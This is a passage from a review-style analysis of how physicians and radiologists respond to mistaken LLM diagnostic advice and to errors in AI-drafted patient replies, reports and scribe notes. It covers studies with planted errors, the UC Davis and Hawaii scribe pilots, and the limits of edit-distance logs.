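The ranges in the third column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis or the step-by-step reasoning avoided GPT-4's wrong answer about 70% of the time or more. When GPT-4 ranked a wrong diagnosis first, radiologists who saw a list usually gave that diagnosis, although the right one was lower on the list in three of the seven cases.

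Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor given a list of five possible diagnoses chooses among them and stops looking for a sixth, whereas a chain of reasoning gives her steps she can test. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189. This is relevant to the worry about fluent text because the same model wrote both formats, yet doctors agreed with its errors at very different rates.

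The numbers are less reliable than they look in the table. GPT-4 was wrong about only four cases in the step-by-step format, five in the single-diagnosis format and seven in the list. These were not all the same cases, and some may have misled radiologists whatever the format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Like the count of matches in the pathology trial, the table also does not show how many participants would have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

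A study that records doctors' first answers can avoid that problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that when an LLM gave wrong advice, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 64.6% of cases and gave it up in the rest.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect it found resembles that of any wrong information. A doctor may also follow a colleague's mistaken opinion, and nobody would call that automation bias. Zwaan and colleagues argue that how a doctor should respond to AI advice depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate and whether they make different mistakes.

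There are four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| More accurate | Mistakes | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Mostly the same | A family doctor and an AI tool judge rashes from photographs. The tool is right more often, and the blurred photographs that defeat it defeat her too. | Follow the tool. When she overrules it, she will usually be wrong. |
| AI | Different | The tool is better at recognising rare diseases from a written history, but she can see that the patient's eyes are yellow. | Start from the tool's answer and check it against what she alone knows. |
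| Doctor | Mostly the same | A rheumatologist and a chatbot both miss early disease that has no typical signs yet. The chatbot misses plainer cases as well. | Leave the chatbot out. |
| Doctor | Different | An emergency physician is better overall but sometimes forgets that a drug can cause the symptoms. The tool rarely does. | Decide first, then use the tool to look for gaps. |

A doctor and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone only if they make different mistakes and the doctor can tell often enough which of them is right. Suppose one is right in 90% of cases and the other in 70%. If the weaker one also fails in every case the stronger one misses, the pair can be right in at most 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 3% of cases (0.1 × 0.3), so a doctor who always knew which answer to believe would be right in 97%. But exactly one of them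 is right in 34% of cases, and if the doctor decided those by tossing a coin, she would be right in only 80% of all cases, which is worse than the stronger one alone.

Doctors do seem to lose some of the benefit in this way. Medical Economics reports that when AI alone outperformed people, having a person check its work made the results significantly worse. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern with GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The model did well by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, according to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. Written vignettes may exaggerate an AI's lead, because someone else has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include.

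The Spanish and pathology studies suggest that doctors and AI make many of the same mistakes, at least in hard cases. Family doctors who could not see the assistant's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake about 40% of the time. If the errors were independent, doctors and AI would seldom choose the same wrong diagnosis. The overlap may grow when doctors type their own suspicions into the prompt, since *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians enter can make an LLM's advice better or worse.

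Qazi and colleagues planted errors that they meant trained doctors to be able to recognise, so their trial mainly tested cases in which the advice was wrong and the physician had a good chance of being right. Such an experiment tends to show a large loss of accuracy per error, because doctors would have got many of these cases right without the advice. When a model's natural errors fall on cases that are hard for everyone, following them reduces accuracy less, but a doctor's review is also less likely to catch them.

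Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that the trial doesn't isolate an effect specific to machines. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes experiments on diagnostic suggestions, and the results support their point. Physicians accepted correct suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, and the order in which correct and incorrect suggestions appeared made no difference.

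To test whether the AI label affects how much harm wrong advice does, researchers could give the same wrong paragraph to two groups of doctors, telling one that ChatGPT wrote it and the other that a specialist did. A third group would work without advice. If the paragraph did equal damage under both labels, the cause would be the wrong information, and training doctors to be wary of AI in particular would address the wrong problem. If it did more damage under the ChatGPT label, doctors would be trusting AI more than a specialist. If it did less, they would already be more careful with AI than with each other.

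The comparison would not show how large the problem is in practice. Researchers would also need to know how often specialists and LLMs are wrong about the same kinds of patient, and how often doctors consult each. A doctor might ask a colleague about two patients a week, while an AI tool can offer an opinion on every patient she sees. At the same error rate, she would get far more wrong advice from the tool, even if she trusted both equally.

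### Treatment, tests and triage

Most of this evidence concerns diagnosis. Wrong advice about what to do next, such as sending a patient home or giving him a drug his kidneys cannot clear, could harm him even when the diagnosis is right. The trial by Qazi and colleagues barely tests this, since physicians could earn at most three points per case for the next steps they proposed.

Researchers have tested LLM advice on management mainly to see whether advice without planted errors helps. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor with chest pain. The physicians answered questions about triage, risk and treatment, then reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice. In a later randomised trial of management decisions (summarised by Bokov and colleagues), physicians with GPT-4 scored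 higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and they did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. Neither experiment measured how often physicians would reject a deliberately dangerous plan.

Specialists appeared to resist a chatbot's influence in a trial with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, specialists saw some patients after an LLM chatbot had prepared the referral and others without it. When the researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot, they did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans, and took these results as compelling evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's text.

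That conclusion is reasonable for wholesale copying but weaker for errors. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly what a physician would have written anyway, copying them would not show in the notes. If it gave bad advice about one patient in fifty and the physician followed it, the notes as a group would look almost the same. Researchers running a planted-error experiment on management would have to decide in advance which plans are unsafe. This is harder than deciding which diagnosis is correct, because several treatments may be acceptable for the same patient.

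### Experience, confidence and time pressure

Experience probably helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice, though the best evidence comes from image reading. Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than juniors, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. For LLM advice, Spitzer and colleagues compared radiologists with less than 12 years' experience and those with more. Both groups tended to be most accurate with the step-by-step format, but overall accuracy combines the gains from right advice with the losses from wrong advice, so it cannot show which group was easier to mislead.

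In the Spanish experiment, the assistant raised accuracy by 34.8 points among the doctors who did worst without it and made no clear difference among those who did best. It also appeared to lower accuracy by 7.7 points in the easiest cases. Luck could explain part of both results, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the doctors and the cases by the unassisted results. A doctor who happened to do badly without the assistant would seem to have gained more from it. The researchers present these findings as ideas for further study.

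Doctors seem to be poor judges of when AI is misleading them. Radiologists found GPT-4 about equally helpful in all three formats, including the list that led most of them to repeat its errors. Second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) could not reliably tell whether AI had helped or harmed them. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, greater confidence went with greater reliance on the model.

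The timing of the advice may also matter. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu describes particularly strong deference among physicians who saw an LLM's explanation first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Early advice may have more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

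None of these experiments with LLM advice was designed to test time pressure. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial had the same overall limit and took about ten minutes per case with or without an LLM, which suggests that the limit was not very tight. Spitzer and colleagues set no maximum time. In the Spanish consultations, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had seen more simulated patients in the previous two hours, but chance could explain that result (P = 0.08).

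## Experiments that planted errors in drafts

A doctor who asks an LLM about a diagnosis still has to write her own answer, whereas an AI draft already contains one and goes out under her name if she changes nothing. Experiments on drafts therefore test whether the mistake is still in the text when the clinician has finished with it, which is a simpler question than the one in trials of diagnostic advice.

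### Four flawed replies to patients

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians edited the drafts and sent them in a simulation, so no replies went to patients.

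Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name. Another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

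In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four flawed drafts, or about 2.7 each. Only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each flawed draft without any edits, while at least 13 missed the error in it. So for every flawed draft, at least four physicians edited the text but left the error in.

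The four errors require different kinds of checking. A misspelled drug name is visible in the draft, and some physicians may have seen it and thought it harmless. The vaccination advice looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the guidance has changed. To catch the clot or the ketoacidosis, the physician has to reread the patient's message and assess the symptoms without relying on the reassuring draft. AI drafts also often missed clinical context outside experiments, according to a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

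Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the study had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. Some of the 15 might have thought of a stomach virus without the draft.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. On average, the physicians had noticed only 1.3 flawed drafts in 18 (7%), when 22% were flawed, which may explain why their ratings look complacent given the results.

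Biro and colleagues offer several explanations, among them automation bias, a tendency to read the draft as confirming one's own view, and fatigue and overload among doctors. They also suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most drafts were sound. The experiment varied neither the workload nor the share of flawed drafts, so its results don't show which of these factors mattered. It is also hard to say how the result applies to current tools, because neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project names the model behind the drafts.

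### Taking over the draft's judgement

Both dangerous errors in that study were failures to see that a patient needed help quickly. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had already found signs that physicians adopt a draft's judgements of urgency along with its wording. In their study, run in Boston in 2023, six radiation oncologists each answered 26 invented messages from cancer patients. They first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4's drafts for the same messages until they were fit to send.

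The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Physicians who had not written any of the replies then sorted the content into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The content of the edited replies did not differ detectably from that of the drafts (p = 0.81), but it differed clearly from what the same physicians had written unaided. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to get examined or to state what the doctor would do next, and more likely to educate patients and give advice on self-care.

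This is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors use a draft only to phrase their own opinion. The doctors in this experiment had written down their opinions before they saw the draft, which should have made those opinions easier to keep.

Part of the shift was probably an improvement, though. A busy oncologist who writes 34 words may not have time to include useful explanations, and may be glad to find them in the draft. The loss of direct instructions is more worrying. The physicians judged the draft to pose a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one, not counting any dangers they missed. These risks arose mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged or poorly conveyed how urgent the problem was.

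The physicians also agreed with each other more when they had a draft. Their average agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues list consistency as a possible benefit, but also suspect that the physicians had adopted the LLM's assessment. That suspicion deserves more weight, because two doctors who leave the same draft unchanged agree perfectly even if it is wrong. Danielle Bitterman, one of the study's authors, said in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* that keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

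Newer models draft better replies to patients than the Epic tool many clinics use. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. On a five-point scale, systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39, while Epic's drafts scored 2.95. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing. The study did not measure editing time or establish that the replies were safe.

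### Chest CT reports

A radiology study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), had a more reassuring result. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half of the reports from the standard template, which describes everything as normal, and the other half from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 had produced the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into the template. In half of the cases, the researchers also had it add one to three errors, such as including a finding that wasn't there or leaving out one that was.

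The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts. An independent radiologist read all the signed reports and counted clinically significant errors. Reports averaged 0.27 such errors with drafts and 0.38 with templates, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That is about 8 errors in 30 reports, compared with 11 in 29 (the researchers lost one report to a recording fault). A rough calculation that ignores differences between readers and scans gives a 95% confidence interval from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more, so the pilot can't rule out a serious loss of accuracy.

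Even so, these readers seem to have done better than the physicians did with portal messages. About half of the 30 AI-assisted readings started from a flawed draft, so there were at least about 15 planted errors, and no more than 8 significant errors of any kind remained in the final readings. Unless many of the planted errors were trivial, the readers must have corrected a good share of them.

Several features of the set-up probably helped. Radiologists have to go through the images anyway, and can check the draft against them. Readers spent several minutes on each report. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which drew attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones. A product without the highlighting might do worse.

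The comparison also favored the drafts more than it appears to, because the normal template is itself prewritten text. A radiologist who overlooks a little fluid around the lung will sign "no pleural effusion" from the template just as easily as from a bad draft. The study did not compare the drafts with reports that radiologists dictated from scratch.

Much of the time saving came from one reader, whose average fell from 717 seconds to 398. The second reader's average fell from 361 to 322, and the third's rose from 947 to 1,015, although that reader's median fell slightly. The three rated their likelihood of recommending the system at 5, 9 and 10 out of 10. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it. Acosta and colleagues call for a large trial with real AI drafts before drawing conclusions about vigilance.

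### Readers who know there are errors to find

Gertz and colleagues (2024) put 150 errors into 200 radiology reports and asked radiologists and GPT-4 only to find the errors. These included omissions, insertions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3%, attending (fully qualified) radiologists and residents 80.0%, and GPT-4 82.7%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. The fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds per report.

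The physicians who edited replies to patients caught about a third of the flawed drafts. Their instructions differed from the proofreaders', which probably matters a good deal because instructions change what a reader is trying to do. A proofreader who knows that the reports contain mistakes doubts every sentence and keeps looking after finding one, and spending extra time on a report is part of the task. A doctor with a full inbox is trying to finish the reply, and a fluent draft already looks finished. Each check takes time she doesn't have, and most turn up no errors.

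So the proofreading figures are closer to an upper limit on how many errors radiologists will catch in practice than to a prediction. Radiologists who are looking for such errors recognise most of them but still miss between one in ten and one in five.

The instruction may not explain the whole gap, from about a third to 80% or more, because the texts, errors and specialties also differed. A left-right confusion in a short report is very different from a missed case of ketoacidosis. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same drafts and tell only one group that some contained errors.

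Expert readers can also disagree with researchers about whether an error matters. For *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists marked the errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They made only three marks in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they made an average of 4.2 marks per reading, so they missed some errors. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the fabrications they found as insignificant, since invented findings are often benign.

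A count of "missed" errors may include fabricated sentences that clinicians recognised but decided weren't worth correcting. That is unlikely to explain the results for ketoacidosis or a blood clot, but it might explain why so many physicians left the misspelled drug name uncorrected. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) contains a sensible test for choosing errors to plant. The test, taken from its instructions to an AI reviewer, is whether a clinician would come away with "a meaningfully different understanding of the patient".

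### Discharge notes, and errors the model made itself

One drawback of planted errors is that researchers choose them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead studied errors that a model made itself. A hospital in Seoul had built the model by further training Llama 3 8B, a small LLM released by Meta, on medical text and the hospital's own emergency cases. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases unaided. After an hour's break, they did the same cases in a different order by editing the model's drafts. Their median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds.

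The 50 drafts contained one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced physician kept it.

Five of the six physicians caught the error, but the test used only one error, and on those numbers alone the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The physicians had also written up the same patient about an hour earlier, so they had every opportunity to know that there was no splint. An emergency doctor who takes over at the end of a shift and first learns about the case from the draft is in a much weaker position to notice such an error.

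Six drafts had missing content. The six physicians had written 36 unaided notes for those cases, and 21 of those notes (58%) left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues conclude that the items were probably minor, which is plausible. Few studies make this comparison, and it is useful because a gap in a draft makes the note no worse if the doctor would have left the same gap. The other 15 notes did include the item, but the audit compared the omissions only with the unaided notes, so it doesn't show whether those physicians put the item back when they edited the draft.

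Three other emergency physicians scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written. The unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited ones for completeness (4.34 against 4.23) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38), and the unaided notes scored lowest on both. Editing made the notes more concise and, if anything, a little less accurate. This effect is tiny and may not be real, because the scorers agreed poorly about correctness and the difference disappeared when the researchers used only each scorer's first 50 evaluations. Still, a physician editing a good draft can remove true statements as well as false ones, and counting only planted errors does not measure that loss.

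Results were less reassuring under tighter time limits. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied 100 admissions to New York University's hospitals in December 2023. Each hospital stay had two summaries, one by the patient's own physicians and one by an Epic tool running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents edited both without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

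Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited pairs and found the AI accounts more complete. But they judged the physicians' account freer of fabrications in 52 of 200 comparisons, mostly by a slight margin, and the AI's in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

The residents probably left more fabrications in the AI text because it contained more to begin with, and three minutes were too few to find them. They did not know that an AI had written it, so trust in AI cannot explain the difference unless the style gave the text away. A doctor can leave false statements in because she has no time to compare a page of text with a chart, and telling her to trust AI less wouldn't give her the time. Small and colleagues, whose team included an author from Epic, note that many of the errors were muddled sequences of events. They attribute these to the models' limited capacity for text,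 which forced the tool to work from summaries of summaries. Newer models don't need that workaround.

*CARE* (2026) describes a test from March and April 2026 in which clinicians also left fabrications in the text they edited. The three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, edited LLM summaries with a tool that points out missing content. They left 44% of the fabricated sentences unchanged and removed or rewrote the rest. The test had only three readers, all with a stake in the project, so it shows little more than that the problem persists with models newer than those of 2023.

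Human review can work very well on other kinds of text. *For the record*, a review article on voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study of speech recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition mistakes are often obvious nonsense, like the Dutch scribe's *plantenzorg*, which makes them easier to catch than an LLM's plausible ones.

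### How close the experiments come to a clinic

In the portal study 22% of the drafts were flawed, and in the CT pilot half of them were. Whether these rates are unrealistically high depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found verified failures in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. Errors that could hurt someone were probably far more common in the experiments than they are in clinics. If people watch a tool less closely when it rarely fails, doctors at work would catch an even smaller share of serious errors than the participants did.

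On the other hand, the participants didn't know the patients, which would make the planted errors harder to catch. A family doctor who has treated a child's diabetes for years might think of ketoacidosis at once, whatever the draft suggests, but she doesn't have that advantage when she covers a colleague's inbox. Memory also helps only if it is accurate. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* planted 20 interpreting mistakes in scripted Spanish and English consultations and traced which of them ended up in the notes of two AI scribes. The study didn't test doctors, but a doctor who speaks no Spanish would have heard the interpreter's mistake herself, so her memory of the visit would match the error in the note.

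Participants could be careless because a bad reply harms nobody, but they could also be more careful than usual because they know researchers will read what they send. The experiments can't show which effect is larger. They also don't let participants ignore a draft and write their own reply, as clinicians normally can. In the live systems covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts they were offered and wrote the other replies themselves. If they discard drafts that look wrong, the errors they still have to catch are in the more plausible ones.

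Small samples are the most obvious weakness, and the number of clinicians is only part of it.

| Study | Clinicians | Different flawed drafts | Readings of a flawed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Acosta and colleagues | 3 | 10 | about 15 |
| Song and colleagues (fabrication only) | 6 | 1 | 6 |

With 2,000 physicians, Biro and colleagues could have estimated very precisely how often physicians miss those four errors, but they would have learned nothing more about other errors, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy or a diagnosis copied from someone else's chart. An experiment would need to include many different errors to show how often physicians miss each kind. Ideally, it would use two versions of each draft, one with the error and one without, so that differences between cases are not mistaken for differences between errors.

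None of these experiments used the visit notes that ambient scribes write, or the handoff notes that doctors leave for whoever takes over a patient. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes a set of skills for trainees who use scribes, argues that the safety of these tools rests on the assumptions that the physician is competent to review the note and actually does so. It notes that published studies of scribes have mostly measured documentation time and clinician burden, and have tested neither assumption.

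## How clinicians edit and sign AI-written notes in practice

Hospital software records when a doctor opens an AI-written draft, what she changes and when she signs it, but not whether she has read it. These logs cover far more visits than any experiment. However, nobody planted the errors in these drafts, so there is no list of what the doctor should have caught. Researchers need to know how often the drafts are wrong before they can interpret the logs.

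### How often the drafts are wrong

Published error rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include inconsistencies and omissions. Working with earlier models, Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences in AI-drafted notes were fabricated, and they rated 44% of these fabrications as major. They put missing content at 3.45%. If errors were independent, a 1.47% fabrication rate would mean that about 36% of 30-sentence notes contained at least one fabrication.

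In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise clinicians' notes from 100 emergency visits, then counted the errors in each summary. GPT-4 fabricated content in 42% of its summaries, left out relevant information in 47% and made no errors in only 33%. The researchers used notes with identifying details removed, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 fabrications were guesses at the missing text, which a tool that reads the full record would not have to make. The most dangerous error in the study was one of these guesses, which turned a migraine into vertigo "likely due to a stroke".

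The audit of commercial scribes in *One note in three* found that newer products still make many errors. Scribes that only listen also can't record information that nobody says aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories. The scribe recorded 98% of the details correctly with video and 81% with sound alone. Without video, it got the strength and form of the drug right only 28% of the time, presumably because people often show a packet instead of reading it aloud.

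It is unclear whether AI drafts are worse than the notes doctors write themselves. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that human notes scored higher in all five simulated visits, although the difference was not significant in two. In one visit, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. But *For the record* reports that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness in other studies, and that reviewers often prefer them.

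### The 2024 pilot at UC Davis

The University of California, Davis, health system tried out an ambient scribe in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered, most of them in family or internal medicine, and produced 7,545 notes with it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, though they don't name the scribe's model in their account of the methods.

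The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own visits, 620 in total. The physicians rated 356, usually on the day of the visit, and typically took 38 seconds to fill in the form. The form asked whether the draft left out something they would have included, contained something nobody had said, or misreported or misattributed something that was said. It also asked about bias against vulnerable groups. Physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

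| Type of error | Drafts affected (of 356) | Drafts with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabricated content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information misreported or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The serious errors in the last column came from 19 drafts (5.3%), some of which had more than one. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm. Missing content was the most common problem, but fabrications were about twice as likely to be serious.

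At level 2, one draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. At level 3, another wrongly listed the patient as taking methadone. The level 4 errors included a mistaken instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain and a false statement that the patient had diabetes. A draft with a mistaken instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, received a 5. The totals appear to leave out errors rated 0, such as advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave.

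Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited, and the median share of words changed was 9.0%. In a trade-press commentary, *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) writes that physicians signed off "nearly 15%" of the pilot's notes without edits and presents this as evidence of automation bias. The percentage is correct for the notes with data, but it doesn't establish automation bias. The physicians found nothing wrong with 242 of the 356 drafts they rated (68%), so all the unedited notes could have been correct.

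Physicians also edited drafts for reasons other than errors. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data.

### When the raters are the people who might miss the errors

The physicians who rated the UC Davis drafts were also responsible for correcting them. If a physician overlooked a false statement, the survey counted the draft as sound, and the error may well have gone into the record. The 5.3% is therefore the share of drafts in which physicians noticed a serious error, and the survey did not measure how many they missed.

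The number of serious errors missed depends on how closely the physicians looked. If they noticed 80% of the drafts with serious errors, about the rate at which radiologists found errors when asked to proofread, then 6.7% of all drafts had a serious error and 1.3% had one that nobody noticed. If they noticed only a third, like the physicians who edited replies to patients, then 16% of all drafts had a serious error and nearly 11% had one that nobody noticed. The true figure may be closer to the first case, since the survey asked physicians to look for errors. But they were judging from memory, and someone who has forgotten a patient's remark won't notice that it is missing.

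Physicians can also make the opposite memory error and mark as fabricated something the patient did say. Taylor and colleagues propose that several reviewers compare the notes with transcripts, which would help with both problems. The physicians' own judgement would still help in deciding which omissions matter, because they know what they would have written.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) also relied on self-assessment. It followed 79 clinicians in a Hawaii pilot who used a scribe made by Abridge from December 2024 to February 2025. The clinicians assessed 494 notes and reported that less than a quarter of the text needed editing in 83.6% of them, including 21.1% that needed no edits. They gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two ratings for accuracy.

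Frequent users' notes averaged 6,121 characters during the pilot, or roughly 1,000 words, so "less than a quarter" could mean editing anywhere from one word to nearly 250. The answers also show how much editing clinicians thought a note needed, which is different from how much they did or should have done.

A reviewer can compare an AI-written note with a recording without knowing how the model works, and in Hawaii the recordings and transcripts were available for 30 days. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* says that proprietary model development makes the safety of scribes hard to validate independently, but this isn't a convincing reason to rely on self-assessment.

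### What clinicians change

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine. The sample was 200 notes that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties wrote with two unnamed commercial AI scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Software marked every word that clinicians had added, deleted or replaced. Eight researchers then classified the 713 edited passages, and the team grouped the changes into five themes.

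| Purpose of the edit | In the draft | In the final note |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a detail | A hospitalisation | An emergency department visit |
| Add specialist detail | A general description of hand symptoms | Measured findings for individual fingers |
| Adjust certainty | "due to" | "likely due to" |
| Replace conversational wording | "a disintegrating disc" | "a bulging disc" |
| Reorganise or shorten | Long paragraphs | Bullet points or a numbered plan |

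Most edits concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, with some passages falling into more than one category. One draft listed a patient's dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. Another listed a patient's diagnosis as dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, although the blood test for it had been negative. The clinician changed the diagnosis to a suspected drug rash.

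These examples show that clinicians read at least some drafts closely enough to correct the medical content. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. The researchers also had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so an edit that introduced a mistake into an accurate draft would look the same as a correction.

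In January and February 2026, the same group interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians who used Abridge's scribe, most of them frequently. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports why these clinicians edited the drafts. Twenty-six mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to review, 25 mentioned adding detail for their specialty, 25 mentioned meeting legal or billing requirements, and only 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies. Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss.

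Clinicians also complained that the scribe made their tentative statements definite. One described saying "possibly this" and the AI writing it as certain. Consistent with this complaint, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found in a larger set of notes that when clinicians replaced text in a draft, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. These additions are not always corrections, since some interviewees wrote "low suspicion" to protect themselves legally in case a diagnosis they doubted turned out to be right.

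Other edits only change the vocabulary. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians replaced everyday words with clinical terms in 4,114 note sections, or 5.8% of the total.

Emergency clinicians mostly added text to the drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 clinicians produced 248 notes with a scribe. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. The additions suggest that they noticed missing content or at least wanted more detail. The lack of deletions is harder to interpret, because most drafts would have had no fabrications to remove if fabrications were about as common as the physicians at UC Davis reported.

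### What the logs can prove

*Edit distance* measures how much of the text a clinician changed. At UC Davis, the vendor calculated it as the number of words added, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of words in the final note. Suppose a 200-word draft includes a false diagnosis of diabetes. Removing it might mean deleting three words, or about 1.5% of the note, while turning an accurate paragraph into bullet points could change 60 words, or 30%. The second edit would score 20 times as high, even though only the first makes the patient safer.

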